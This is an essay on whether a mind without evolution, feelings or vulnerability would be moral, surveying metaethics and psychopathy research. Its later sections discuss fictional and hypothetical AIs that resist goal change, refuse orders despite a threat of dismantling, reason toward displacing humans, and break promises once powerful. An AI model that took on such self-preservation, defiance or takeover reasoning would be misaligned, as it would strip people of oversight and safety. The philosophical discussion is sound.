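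This is less reassuring about a being with no evolutionary past or upbringing. Evolution and upbringing gave human beings a mixture of attachments that makes single-minded cruelty hard to sustain. A being without that history might start with one aim, and thinking harder would only help it pursue that aim, which could be cruelty but could equally be comforting everyone it met. On Street's view, the being's reasons depend on the values it begins with, and a being that valued nothing would have no reasons.

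Korsgaard answers that Caligula treats cruelty as worth pursuing because he has chosen it. He must therefore value his own power of choice, and his victims have the same power. But he can reply that he values it only in himself. Korsgaard then needs her argument that reasons are public, and Caligula is a difficult case for it. He understands his victims' pleas perfectly, rather than hearing them as noise, and he enjoys them because he understands them. He is obviously wicked, but it is hard to see where he has reasoned badly. Velleman's theory doesn't guarantee that he has made a mistake either, since a man with a single passion might find himself very easy to understand.

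### The Darwinian dilemma

A moral realist can say that Caligula is mistaken even though his values are consistent, because cruelty is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. The realist then has to explain how anyone could know this. Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) argues that evolution makes this very hard to explain. Natural selection strongly influenced which things we value. Most people think they have reason to stay alive, look after their children and repay kindness, and creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. Street uses lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't theirs, to make much the same point that Darwin made with hive-bees.

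The realist has to say whether natural selection's influence on our values has anything to do with the moral truth. If it doesn't, our ancestors were like a sailor who wants to reach Bermuda but lets the wind and tides carry his boat, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values turned out to be correct. Street argues that reflection can't guide us to the truth, because we can test a value only against our other values, which selection also influenced.

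Alternatively, selection might have favoured people who could recognise moral truths. Street thinks this is poor science because a simpler explanation works better. People who felt that they had to protect their children raised more of them, and the feeling would have had this effect whether or not they really had this duty. Biologists can therefore explain the feeling without mentioning moral truths.

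A being with no evolutionary past escapes this influence, but that doesn't by itself make it a better judge of morality than we are. Street says her dilemma arises for any cause, not just evolution, that shapes most of a creature's values and that scientists can explain without moral truths. The being's values might come from engineers, who evolved, or from chance, if lightning made it. A being with no values would have nothing to distort its judgement, but it would also have no basis for moral conclusions. It could learn that fire burns children and that bystanders rush to pull them out, but it couldn't conclude from this that anybody should.

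Experience might give the being something to reason from, since many people think that anyone who has been in pain knows that pain is bad. Street argues that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature is already inclined to avoid or stop it. Some patients report that after taking certain drugs they still feel the same sensation but no longer mind it. If Street is right, a newly made being could feel the full sensation of touching a hot stone and learn nothing about badness, unless something had already made it mind the sensation.

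### Could it work out morality like arithmetic?

Moral realists often compare ethics with mathematics. Derek Parfit thought we can see that we have a reason to avoid future agony, much as we can see that one and one make two. We seem to know a good deal about numbers even though they don't cause our beliefs about them. A being without ancestors could prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and perhaps it could also discover that cruelty is wrong, a view the Mu'tazilites might have shared.

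The comparison with mathematics assumes that moral starting points are as hard to doubt as mathematical ones. Avicenna's newcomer could doubt that lying is bad, though not that a whole is greater than its part. A being unsure of its arithmetic could also check it by counting pebbles, but there is no similar way to check whether agony matters.

Chappell (2012) offers a more modest defence in *Knowing What Matters*. He repeats Parfit's example of a despot who demands proof that a clock is right but forbids any assumption about the correct time. Nobody could satisfy him, but that doesn't show that the clock is wrong. Similarly, nobody can defend their moral beliefs to someone who doubts all of them at once. If we met aliens, we would think well of them if they were kind and badly of them if they enjoyed torture, however they came to be that way. Chappell concludes that moral knowledge requires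 the right psychology, which might include treating the badness of pain as a starting point, and that the origin of this psychology doesn't matter.

Street compares insisting that your own values are the true ones to insisting that you have won the lottery when your only evidence is your ticket. A vast number of value systems are possible, and believers in most of them would be just as confident. Chappell replies that every lottery ticket has the same chance of winning, but the moral truth was not picked at random. He sees no reason to think that pain is as likely to be good as bad.

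This seems a fair defence of our own confidence, but it helps the being less. A being that happens to have the right psychology can know moral truths from its first day, but one that starts out thinking pain is good can reason just as carefully and defend its belief in the same way. Chappell accepts that such a view is structurally sound but wrong in substance. Reasoning would then be enough only for a being that happened to start with the right psychology.

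Some realists try to avoid Street's argument by giving up the idea that our beliefs track moral truths. T. M. Scanlon, for instance, thinks that each field's own standards settle what is true in it, so truths about reasons don't need to be part of the world that science describes. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that this approach escapes Street's original dilemma but faces another version of it.

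Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer agree with Street that evolution discredits most common moral beliefs, but they make an exception for universal benevolence, the principle that we have a reason to do as much good as possible for all sentient beings, impartially. They argue that natural selection can't explain this belief, so it probably came from reason. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, replies that all evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs are speculative accounts of how they might have arisen. He argues that he can offer such an account for benevolence too, so these accounts either discredit benevolence along with the other beliefs or discredit none of them.

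An unevolved being might provide better evidence than either side has. Korsgaard, explaining an argument by Bernard Williams, describes visitors from Jupiter who hear or feel colours instead of seeing them. If they reached the same theory of wavelengths as we did, we would have good reason to think that both of us had discovered something real. Likewise, if a being with no ancestors and no knowledge of human opinions reasoned its way to universal benevolence, our evolution could not explain the agreement. Korsgaard expects the visitors to share our most general concepts, such as "right" and "good", because anyone who has to decide what to do faces the questions these words name. She thinks the visitors might answer those questions differently because they might face different problems.

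A being might discover that cruelty is wrong and still not care. Some philosophers reply that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being at least slightly motivated to avoid it, which is a weaker version of Hare's view. But a stronger motive may override a slight one. Dung (2024) argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that moral realism and this view of motivation, even together, would not guarantee that a superintelligent machine had good goals.

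### God as a test case

Theologians have long discussed God as a being with no ancestors, no equals and nothing to fear. God is an imperfect match for the being in question, because believers think God deals with the same people throughout their lives. But nobody can benefit or injure God, so the usual advantages of good behaviour can't explain why God would be good.

Richard Swinburne argued in *The Coherence of Theism* (1977) that perfect goodness follows from complete knowledge and perfect freedom. He thought that anyone who recognises one act as better than another thereby has a reason to do it. People do something worse only because they are ignorant or because something other than reason, such as a craving, influences them. God knows which acts are good and has no cravings, so God never does wrong and does the best act whenever there is one. Sometimes there may be no best act. For example,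 if God could always have created one more happy creature, no number would be best, and God would do something good.

This would explain how a being with no stake in morality could still follow it. But Swinburne assumes that there are moral truths and that recognising them is enough to motivate someone with no contrary desires. A follower of Hume would object that a being without desires would have no motive to do anything. Swinburne's argument also requires knowledge and freedom from contrary desires, which invulnerability doesn't guarantee. Our being has nothing to fear from the swimmer, but it may not know how cold she will be without her coat, or it may keep the coat because it likes the colour.

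Mark Murphy accepts that God is perfectly rational but denies that God must therefore promote the welfare of creatures. In *God's Own Ethics* (2017), he relies on the idea that a reason can make an act sensible without requiring it. For example, the beauty of a concert is a good reason to go, but you could sensibly stay at home. Murphy thinks that the welfare of creatures gives God reasons of this kind, whereas human morality often requires us to protect one another. On this view, God may allow an earthquake that a decent person would prevent, but Murphy thinks that God would never aim at anyone's suffering.

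Murphy's argument depends on God being perfect and lacking nothing of value whether or not creatures flourish. It doesn't excuse a being that is merely invulnerable, because invulnerability isn't perfection. A man in armour is no better than he would be without it, and it is no more reasonable for him to let a stranger freeze.

Brian Davies, a philosopher and Dominican friar, denies that God is a moral agent. In *The Reality of God and the Problem of Evil* (2006), he argues that moral agents are creatures with duties, who need virtues to live well as the kind of creature they are. He thinks that God, as the maker of everything, belongs to no kind and has no duties. Davies still calls God good, but he doesn't mean morally good.

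Most of this doesn't apply to the being in question, because it did not create the world and lives in it alongside everyone else. Davies's point about virtue may apply, though, and it resembles Foot's view that people need to be able to rely on one another's promises. If honesty is a virtue because human beings can't live well without it, a being that could live just as well by lying would lack that reason to be honest. The swimmer would still need her coat, but on this account her need would not make honesty one of the being's virtues.

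## Does a moral code depend on feeling?

The being might know exactly how cold the swimmer will be without her coat and feel nothing about it. Sentimentalism is the view that moral judgement depends on feelings such as sympathy, guilt and resentment. On this view, such a being could recite moral rules but could not hold them.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume observed that moral convictions move people to act, which he thought reasoning alone could not do. A traveller can work out by reasoning which path leads to a well, but she won't take it unless she wants water. Hume concluded that moral convictions don't come from reason alone. He also argued that people who examine a murder will find motives, intentions and a death, but no wickedness until they notice their own disapproval.

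Smith traced disapproval to imagination. When we see somebody about to strike a stranger's leg, we draw back our own, and when we think an attacker deserves punishment, we share the victim's resentment. An invulnerable being has never had to protect itself from injury, so it might find it hard to imagine what the victim feels.

In Jesse Prinz's more exact version, thinking that stealing is wrong means being disposed to feel guilty if you steal and angry if others do. You don't have to feel either emotion at the moment, so a man who is asleep can still think stealing is wrong. But somebody who could never feel guilt or anger about theft would know only that other people call it wrong.

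A being might need feelings to learn moral rules, to judge by them, or to care about following them. It can need feelings for one of these but not another, since a person who learned a rule through feeling might later apply it without any.

### Care that began with offspring

The philosopher Patricia Churchland gives sentimentalism a biological basis in *Braintrust* (2011). Every animal's brain has to look after its own body, for example by keeping it warm and fed. Churchland argues that in mammals, whose young are born helpless, evolution extended this self-care to offspring. A mother rat becomes distressed when her pups are cold or missing, and calms down when they are safe. In some species the same attachment later spread to mates, relatives and companions. Moral rules came last, as intelligent animals that already cared about one another looked for ways to live together.

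Much of Churchland's evidence concerns voles. Prairie voles form lasting pairs and montane voles don't, and the two species differ in where their brains respond to oxytocin and vasopressin, hormones involved in attachment. But in 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues bred prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors and found that they still formed pairs. This weakens the case for oxytocin but not Churchland's more general claim that attachment came before rules.

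If she is right, the being in question lacks the whole sequence. It has no offspring, and it may have no body that needs looking after. But her theory concerns how mammals came to care, and a being might come to care in some other way. The theory would be stronger evidence against such a being having a moral code if people who lack ordinary concern for others had no grasp of morality.

### What psychopaths know

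Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include lack of empathy, lack of guilt, dishonesty and poor self-control. Sentimentalists often use psychopaths as evidence that morality depends on feeling. Prinz, quoted in Sackris's *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, thinks they "seem to comprehend morality, but they really don't".

The best-known support comes from an experiment that the psychologist James Blair published in 1995. He used a task designed for children. The experimenter describes moral offences, such as hitting another child, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class, then asks whether each would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three usually answer that talking would be fine but hitting would still be wrong. Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other men held in secure hospitals. The psychopaths tended not to make the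 distinction, and they mentioned the victim's welfare less often when explaining why an act was wrong.

Blair's explanation, in *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy*, is that a child learns hitting is bad because the victim's distress is unpleasant to the child and so works as a punishment. A child who wasn't bothered by tears wouldn't learn this. In another study, Blair and his colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopaths in prison and to other prisoners, and measured how much their skin sweated. The psychopaths sweated less than the others at crying faces, but both groups sweated equally at sharks and snakes. Learning this way wouldn't require a being to meet anyone twice, because a stranger's tears can be unpleasant straight away, but it would require tears to bother the being in the first place.

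The 1995 result is weak evidence, though. Sackris points out that only six of the ten psychopaths failed to make the distinction. Blair had predicted that they would treat hitting as a mere breach of convention, but those who failed insisted instead that talking in class would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Blair suggested that they wanted to seem reformed to get released sooner. Levy (2013) observes in *Psychopaths and blame* that the answers might equally mean that these men regarded every rule as a moral one.

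In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues asked 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy to sort acts by whether they would be wrong even without a rule against them. They told the prisoners in advance that half the acts were wrong in this way, to discourage them from condemning everything in order to seem virtuous. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts, although intelligence and some individual features of psychopathy did.

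Levy thinks this changed the question. Blair had asked the men what they thought was wrong, whereas Aharoni's prisoners had to work out which acts most people would put in each half of the list. An anthropologist can do that for a society whose morality she rejects. Levy also notes that prisoners with the emotional features of psychopathy, such as lack of empathy, did somewhat worse. He suspects that psychopaths can learn how other people use the word "wrong" without believing the acts are wrong. He may be right, but his explanation makes the sentimentalist's claim hard to test, because any correct answer could come from someone who was only predicting what others think.

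Larger reviews have found little sign of moral blindness. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies of 4,376 people. In some studies, people judged whether it was right to kill one person to save several, and in others they ranked reasons for and against an act. Psychopathy correlated with unusual answers at 0.16 in the first kind of study and 0.10 in the second, so it accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in either. An unusual answer also isn't necessarily amoral, since someone who would push a man off a bridge to save five others may be following a principle.

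Psychopathy may be linked more to what people would do than to what they judge to be right. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students were asked, for ten moral dilemmas, whether they would sacrifice someone for the greater good and whether doing so was acceptable. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. In *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions*, 32 people rated how wrong everyday offences were, and their ratings were also unrelated to their psychopathic traits. Both studies used ordinary volunteers, so probably few were psychopaths. Still, the results fit the idea that a person can know what is wrong without caring much about it, which would mean that feeling matters more for following a moral code than for understanding one.

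### Kennett's argument from autism

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued in *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002) against explaining psychopaths' behaviour by their lack of empathy. Researchers at the time widely believed that autistic people lacked empathy too, yet many autistic people are conscientious. Kennett thought they build a conscience out of rules and reasons. They may not notice that a remark has hurt somebody, but once they find out, they treat the hurt as a reason not to make such remarks again. She concluded that moral agency depends on a concern to act for good reasons, as Kant held, and that psychopaths lack this concern even in managing their own lives.

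Temple Grandin, an autistic scientist who designs equipment for handling cattle, writes that she has no social intuition, so she relies on logic and sorts rules by importance. She puts "really bad things", such as murder, in one category and courtesy in another. She calls parking illegally "illegal but not bad". She worked out for herself a distinction much like the one Blair tested.

Victoria McGeer replied that Kennett had found a different feeling rather than an absence of feeling. Autistic people often find the social world bewildering, and many have a passion for order, which McGeer thinks can grow into a concern that things be as they ought to be. She describes three sources of human morality: compassion for individuals, concern about one's place in a group, and concern for order on a larger scale. Autistic people might rely more on the third. Kennett could answer that a love of order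 is only a taste, like wanting books in alphabetical order, until a person sees reasons for one order over another. But McGeer's argument requires only that reasons would not move people who had no such passion.

Hume thought that some feeling or desire must motivate moral action, but his followers can also reply that this need not be the ability to read faces. In *Autism, Morality and Empathy*, Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith question whether autism challenges Hume's view. They distinguish thinking about other people in relation to oneself from thinking about them independently of oneself, and suggest that this distinction may explain an autistic sense of morality better than a single concept of empathy does.

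Kennett's starting point also looks doubtful. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) criticises philosophers for relying on weak evidence that autistic people lack empathy, which led one of them to exclude autistic people from the moral community. Blair showed 20 autistic children the kinds of pictures he had shown to psychopaths, and they responded to other people's distress much as other children did. In 2007 Kimberley Rogers and colleagues gave questionnaires to 21 adults with Asperger syndrome and 21 without it. Those with Asperger syndrome reported more difficulty seeing things from another person's point of view, but just as much concern for others and more distress of their own when somebody was suffering.

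So autistic people are not an example of conscience without concern for others, and Kennett's argument for Kant is weaker than it seemed. It does show that a person can replace quick social intuition with explicit rules and still be thoroughly moral. A being that couldn't read human faces could do the same.

All these people had human ancestors and grew up among adults who praised, scolded and comforted them. Grandin had existing rules to sort, and psychopaths have heard all their lives what other people call wrong. Neither group lacks feelings in general. Psychopaths, for example, enjoy things, get angry and are startled by snakes. The studies therefore suggest which feelings a person with a human past and a society can partly do without, but not what would happen if all feeling were missing from the start.

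### Does the being need something to lose?

Neuroscientists have another reason to connect morality with vulnerability. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building machines that have to keep themselves intact. A living body must keep its temperature, water and sugar within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. Damasio thinks feelings are the mind's experience of how well this is going. Thirst is unpleasant because the body needs water, and this feeling makes a glass of water matter to the drinker. Nothing matters in this way to an ordinary robot, which will work until it breaks. Man and Damasio suggested giving robots soft, sensor-filled skins that could tear, so that the robots would need to protect themselves and might develop something equivalent to feeling.

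A machine that protected itself wouldn't necessarily protect anyone else, so they also wanted to link its feelings to those of others. Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues developed this idea in 2023, arguing that a machine able to predict people's emotions without sharing any would resemble a sociopath. They said engineers should make machines artificially vulnerable, so that the machines can learn from their own needs what other creatures' needs are like.

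Naoto Yoshida and Man tested part of the proposal with pairs of simulated agents. Each agent had an internal energy level that fell over time, and learned by trial and error to keep it near a target. In one of three settings, only one agent could reach food, which it could eat or pass to its partner. In some runs, it could observe how hungry the partner was. In others, the researchers coupled the two agents' internal states, so that the partner's hunger also worsened the condition of the agent with food. Agents learned to help only when their states were coupled.

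The coupling, λ, works like relatedness in Hamilton's rule. If an agent tries to minimise its own hunger plus λ times its partner's, and passing some food adds 1 to its own hunger and takes 3 off its partner's, it passes the food when λ is above one third. If λ is zero, it keeps the food, however accurately it can see its partner's state. This follows almost directly from what the researchers set the agents to minimise. The result illustrates that information about suffering doesn't by itself motivate anyone, but it doesn't show that the agents felt anything or held themselves to a standard.

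The same arithmetic suggests that an agent needs no hunger of its own to help. If it loses nothing by passing food, it will help whenever λ is above zero. The coupling produces the help, and the agent's own needs can only reduce it. An agent might still have to be vulnerable to understand what hunger is, as Christov-Moore and colleagues believe.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that even an agent with no experiences could know that people in pain want it to stop, recognise when they are in pain, and count this as a reason to help, just as someone who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters that another person is one. Carissa Véliz objects that an agent needs at least some experience of pleasure and pain to understand these things about pain. Semler admits that no existing agent could settle the matter, but asks what the missing experience would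 add for an agent that already knew when pain occurs, how bad it is and what stops it.

Semler defines a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. A being could then want others to be well without any warm feeling about it. This answers part of Hume's argument, since Hume's traveller needs to want water but needn't feel a pang. It doesn't explain where the desire would come from. In *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, Søvik (2022) says people's characters form as they act, experience the results as good or bad, and remember them when they next choose. Praise and blame work in the same way. Søvik thinks a robot without consciousness could go through a similar process. But for the being in question, the results would have to count as good or bad even though nobody could ever harm it.

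A strictly invulnerable being can't have the kind of sympathy that hurts. If it suffered whenever the swimmer suffered, anyone could hurt it by hurting her. It could still want her to be safe and act on that, as a calm doctor does, provided that failing to get what it wants for her doesn't count as a harm to it. It could also feel guilt, which would come from its own actions.

### Campolo's curse

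Michele Campolo, who writes about building artificial agents that reason independently about morality, has imagined a person much like this. A curse leaves you unable to feel anything good or bad. Injuries don't hurt, nothing is fun, and you are never anxious, sad or curious. You also can't die, and any wound heals at once. Nobody else is under the curse, and you can't lift it. You still understand the world, so when you see a woman laughing, you know she feels good, though you can't remember what that is like. Campolo asks what you would do.

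Campolo guesses that at least some people under the curse would help others. The story uses the philosopher Michael Huemer's division of human motives into appetites, emotions, concern for one's own interests, and impartial reasons. The curse removes the first two and leaves you few interests of your own to protect. You still know that other people's lives can go well or badly, and helping them is the only thing that seems worth doing. Campolo infers that feeling good about helping isn't the main reason people help, and that engineers could build a machine in roughly the cursed person's state that would also act morally.

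Campolo argues that any conscious agent would act morally if it knew enough. The argument assumes an agent that can feel good and bad. Such an agent learns to reason well, because false beliefs often prevent it from getting what it wants. It also learns that agony is worth avoiding. If it could press a button to prevent its own great suffering later, it would do so because of what it knows about pain, since it isn't in pain yet. Campolo thinks it would also press the button to spare a stranger, even if it would feel neither guilt nor pity for doing nothing, because it has the same knowledge about pain.

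The comparison is good because it shows that people can act to prevent pain they don't feel now. (Thomas Nagel made a similar comparison between prudence and altruism in 1970.) But the two cases differ in whose pain it is. Most agents already care about their own future, and they press the first button because of this concern and what they know about pain. A selfish agent could know everything about the stranger's pain and still not press the second. That agent would be ruthless, but it need not have missed any fact.

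Campolo also considers an agent that suspects nothing matters. Such an agent loses nothing by helping people if it is right, and helping may be very important if it is wrong, so even a small chance that suffering matters should be enough reason to help. But there is also a small chance that suffering is good, or that what matters is the arrangement of grains of sand. Campolo replies that these views are much less credible than the view that suffering is bad. Most people would agree, but a being without feelings or ancestors might have no reason to. It would also have to want to do what matters, if anything does.

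The cursed person has an advantage over such a being because she has a past. She may have spent thirty years caring about people before the curse, and she keeps her memories, habits and promises. A nurse might go on nursing because she has always thought it worth doing. By the same reasoning, a man who had cared only about his stamp collection might go on collecting stamps. To test whether understanding alone is enough, we would have to imagine somebody born under the curse, who had never wanted anything. It is much harder to believe that this person would get up and help rather than sit still.

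Some patients with brain damage do sit still. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described people who spent hours doing and thinking nothing, without being bored or unhappy, after damage to structures deep in both sides of the brain. They could reason normally when somebody prompted them. Damage further forward in the brain had dulled the emotional reactions of one of Damasio's patients, who spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for an appointment. When Damasio suggested one of them, the man simply agreed. These people had ordinary lives and values before they were ill, and losing feeling or drive did not turn them into altruists. But brain damage only roughly matches the curse, because it may also impair the ability to start or finish a decision.

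Sackris uses a similar point against the usual picture of psychopaths. If feelings help us make every kind of choice, someone without them should have as much trouble choosing lunch as choosing right from wrong. Human decisions may depend on feeling because of how our brains evolved. A being of another design could rank its options by some other means, and if it ranked the swimmer's safety high, it would return her coat without feeling anything. Prinz would still deny that it thought stealing was wrong. Semler would ask what was missing if it understood why she needed the coat and returned it for that reason.

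## What do stories about amoral artificial minds show?

A being without feelings might rank the swimmer's safety high, or it might care most about something we find pointless. Several writers have imagined minds like this, usually artificial ones, to argue about whether intelligence leads to morality.

The creatures in Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) live to sort pebbles into heaps of the correct size. They argue fiercely about which sizes are correct but can't explain what makes them so. A leader named Biko once built a heap of 91, and educated opinion took centuries to turn against that number. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher from the country that built these heaps put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, and even that country reluctantly agreed to stop building them.

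Readers can work out that the correct sizes are prime numbers, though the creatures can't. Heaps of 91 and 1,957 are both incorrect, because 91 is 7 times 13 and 1,957 is 19 times 103. When the creatures start to build artificial minds, a few relativists warn that the machines might prefer heaps of 8. Most of the others think this is absurd, because any mind clever enough to be dangerous would surely see that 8 is wrong.

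Yudkowsky is making fun of people who expect every intelligent mind to share human values. We understand correct heaps better than the creatures do, but we have no wish to build any. One reader objected that a very intelligent machine told to make correct heaps would spot the pattern immediately and never make a heap of 8. This assumes that the machine would want to do what its builders meant.

The fable separates knowing a standard from caring about it. It is not an argument against moral truth, because in the story there is a fact about which heaps are correct, and the relativists are wrong to think that the rejection of 91 was only a change of fashion. A moral realist could accept that distinction and still find the comparison unfair, because a heap of 8 hurts nobody. The creatures' rule would pass Hare's formal test but fail Foot's test of content, so it is debatable whether they have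 a moral code.

### Bostrom's paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), imagined a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Like Gibbard's Caligula, it is perfectly consistent, but unlike him it isn't cruel, because it doesn't care whether anyone suffers. It might understand ethics very well. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence, meaning a mind far better than the best human minds in almost every field, would surpass us in moral thinking to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning.

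The example relies on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. For example, a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

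Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. Derek Parfit describes a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this man is irrational, but Bostrom replies that he could still be an excellent planner, which is all the thesis requires. Likewise, there might be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent, but a machine could be unable to grasp them and still be very good at achieving its goals. The thesis is therefore compatible with Kant's view of morality, since Kant meant more by "reason" than skill at planning.

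In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis and points out how much its opponents have to claim. They must hold that there is some goal that no efficient program could ever pursue, and that a whole society would fail to write such a program even with a million years and huge resources. These claims are hard to believe. But someone could reject them and still think an immoral superintelligence is unlikely, since Bostrom says the thesis is about what is logically possible, not what would be easy to build.

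Bostrom argues that an agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. The paperclip machine would make fewer paperclips if it started to value something else, so it has a reason to avoid the change. Bostrom compares it to a true friend, who would not try to become somebody who wanted to hurt you. He adds that the argument applies only to agents with a clear top goal, which people may not have. The machine's resistance to changing its goals therefore follows partly from how Bostrom designed it.

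### Lem's bored strategist

In Stanisław Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*, the Pentagon wants a computer that can plan wars better than any general. Its engineers can't design such a mind, so they breed it inside a national computer network, where 65 generations develop in about ten years. They build obedience to the President and concern for the national interest into the later machines, as evolution built the sexual urge into human beings, instead of teaching them ethics as people teach children. A professor warns that a machine may still cross an "axiological threshold" and begin to question every value its makers gave it.

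When the staff start on the year's plans for nuclear attack, the computer Golem XIV announces that it has no interest in Pentagon doctrine or in America's position in the world. It doesn't change its mind when they threaten to dismantle it, and it later lectures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The scientist who introduces the lectures thinks that curiosity is the only trait it shares with us.

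Golem tells its audience that love and pity are ways evolution controls living things, and that Golem itself has no love and wants none. But it isn't hostile. It argues that since evolution can be cruel without being a person, there could also be good will "behind which stands no one". It says it fulfils people's wishes unless doing so would cause harm.

Lem and Bostrom disagree about what intelligence does to an agent's original aims. Bostrom's machine protects its goal, while Lem's Golem outgrows the goals its makers tried hardest to make permanent. But losing them doesn't make Golem moral in any familiar sense. It refuses to plan a nuclear war because the subject bores it, though a conscientious officer might refuse in almost the same words. Its limit on harm could be a standard it holds itself to or only a habit.

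Lem later said that while writing the book he came to think that a mind could exist without a personality. He agreed with some of Golem's opinions about the accidental origin of human beings, but not with its opinion that we could do without our emotions.

### Taylor's moral machine

Jessica Taylor's short story "Moral Reality Check" (2023) is about a system trained to predict human writing. Predicting that somebody will buy groceries is easier if you know their long-term goals. Derek, an engineer, thinks the system predicts these goals by treating them as a distorted version of what a purely rational and moral agent would want, with evolution as one source of the distortion. He strengthens the system's concepts of reason and morality, and then he and a sceptical colleague, Janet, question it.

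The system argues that morality forbids treating yourself as a special case. If Alice justifies stealing from Bob by saying that she would rather have the money, Bob could justify robbing her in the same way. The system says a truly moral machine would cooperate with its copies even when it expected nothing in return. But it would regard most humans as cheats, since they break even their own laws, and it would not leave them in charge of much of the universe. It wouldn't need to kill them, because they might die out after machines outcompeted them for work and bought their land. Janet is frightened, mostly because she finds the reasoning good.

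She and Derek then train a second version to criticise the first. Its first objection is that a ban on special treatment doesn't specify what an agent should aim at, so an agent with horrible aims could obey it consistently. Its other objections are that people may be unable to meet the first system's standard, and that displacing a whole population can be a form of genocide even if nobody is murdered. These are good objections, and the first also applies to Hare's formal test.

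Taylor's first system has the strongest claim to a moral code of any mind in the four stories, and it may be the one people would least like to argue with. It has no evolutionary past, but it learned its morality from the writings of people who have one. If it agreed with Kant, that would not be independent evidence that Kant was right, because it had presumably read him or people he influenced.

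None of the four is quite the being in our question, as the table shows.

| Mind | Evolutionary past? | Meets the same parties again? | Can others harm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble sorters | perhaps; Yudkowsky leaves it open | yes | yes, they fight wars |
| Paperclip machine | no | possibly | hardly, once it is powerful |
| Golem XIV | bred in a network, not by nature | yes | yes, by dismantling it |
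| Taylor's system | no, but it learned from people who had one | yes, including its own copies | yes, by shutting it down |

The stories are mainly about origins, because only the paperclip machine is nearly invulnerable, and all four minds can deal with the same individual more than once.

### Is an amoral mind what we should expect?

Bostrom contrasts a built mind with an intelligent alien. The alien evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its offspring. If its species was social, it might also be loyal to its group, resent freeloaders and worry about its reputation. A built mind need not care about any of this. Its only goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach, and Bostrom thinks a machine with such a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human values. But he also mentions that a detailed copy of a human brain might have our motives. Like Swampman,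 the copy would have human dispositions even though it had no parents.

In a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, a writer using the name A. Nobody argues that humans became moral because cooperation helped them survive. An advanced machine will face no such pressure, according to the essay, so it will not become moral unless somebody designs it to be. Even then, the writer expects competition to favour machines without moral limits. As an example, the writer claims that Superman beats the villain Zod only because the plot requires it, since Superman has to protect bystanders and Zod doesn't.

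One commenter accused the essay of a double standard for assuming that intelligence, which also evolved, can exist in a machine while treating morality as tied to its biological origins. The author replied that a machine could be moral if its makers deliberately made it so, and that the essay's claim was only that morality would not appear by itself as intelligence increased. The author added that machines have already shown some intelligence, but that nobody has explained how morality would emerge in them. The reply is reasonable, but in making it the author gives up any suggestion that morality needs an evolutionary past and is left with only a prediction about what engineers will build and what competition will reward.

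The same commenter complained that the essay never defined morality, and the author answered that the definition made no difference. But the definition does matter, because on a purely functional one, a machine that kept a society's rules only to avoid being switched off would still count as having a morality.

Other readers compared evolution with the training of machines. Natural selection favours reproduction, but it produced people who use contraception and give kidneys to strangers. Training rewards success by some measure, and it might also produce concerns that nobody intended. The author replied that human morality came from thousands of competing pressures, whereas designers choose what training rewards. This might make accidental kindness less likely, but designers could also reward kindness on purpose.

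Another reader asked why psychopaths don't rule the world if having no morals is such an advantage. The author replied, among other things, that psychopaths don't cooperate well with one another. This weakens the argument from competition, because it implies that trustworthy agents can defeat stronger ones by working together. The argument is more convincing for a single machine so powerful that it needs no allies and no enemy can threaten it.

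### Would it keep its promises?

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the If Anyone Builds It site (which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares), argues that people who can still shut down a young machine shouldn't let it grow in exchange for a promise to share the universe with them later. Once the machine was powerful enough, nobody could punish it for breaking its word, and it probably wouldn't value promises for their own sake.

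The argument about value starts from the puzzle of why any animal would evolve feelings about keeping an agreement after the other side has done its part. The site gives the usual explanation, that a good reputation is valuable among people who meet repeatedly. It adds that natural selection could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than a tendency to cheat only when it was safe. A machine could learn when promises are useful without acquiring this dislike, just as it could investigate the world without enjoying murder mysteries.

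Human honour is also unreliable. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of Europeans who broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist, much as Hume had described. A machine that had learned to talk like an honourable person might behave honourably while it was weak, but according to the site this would probably not last, just as most adults don't feel bound by what they promised when they were four.

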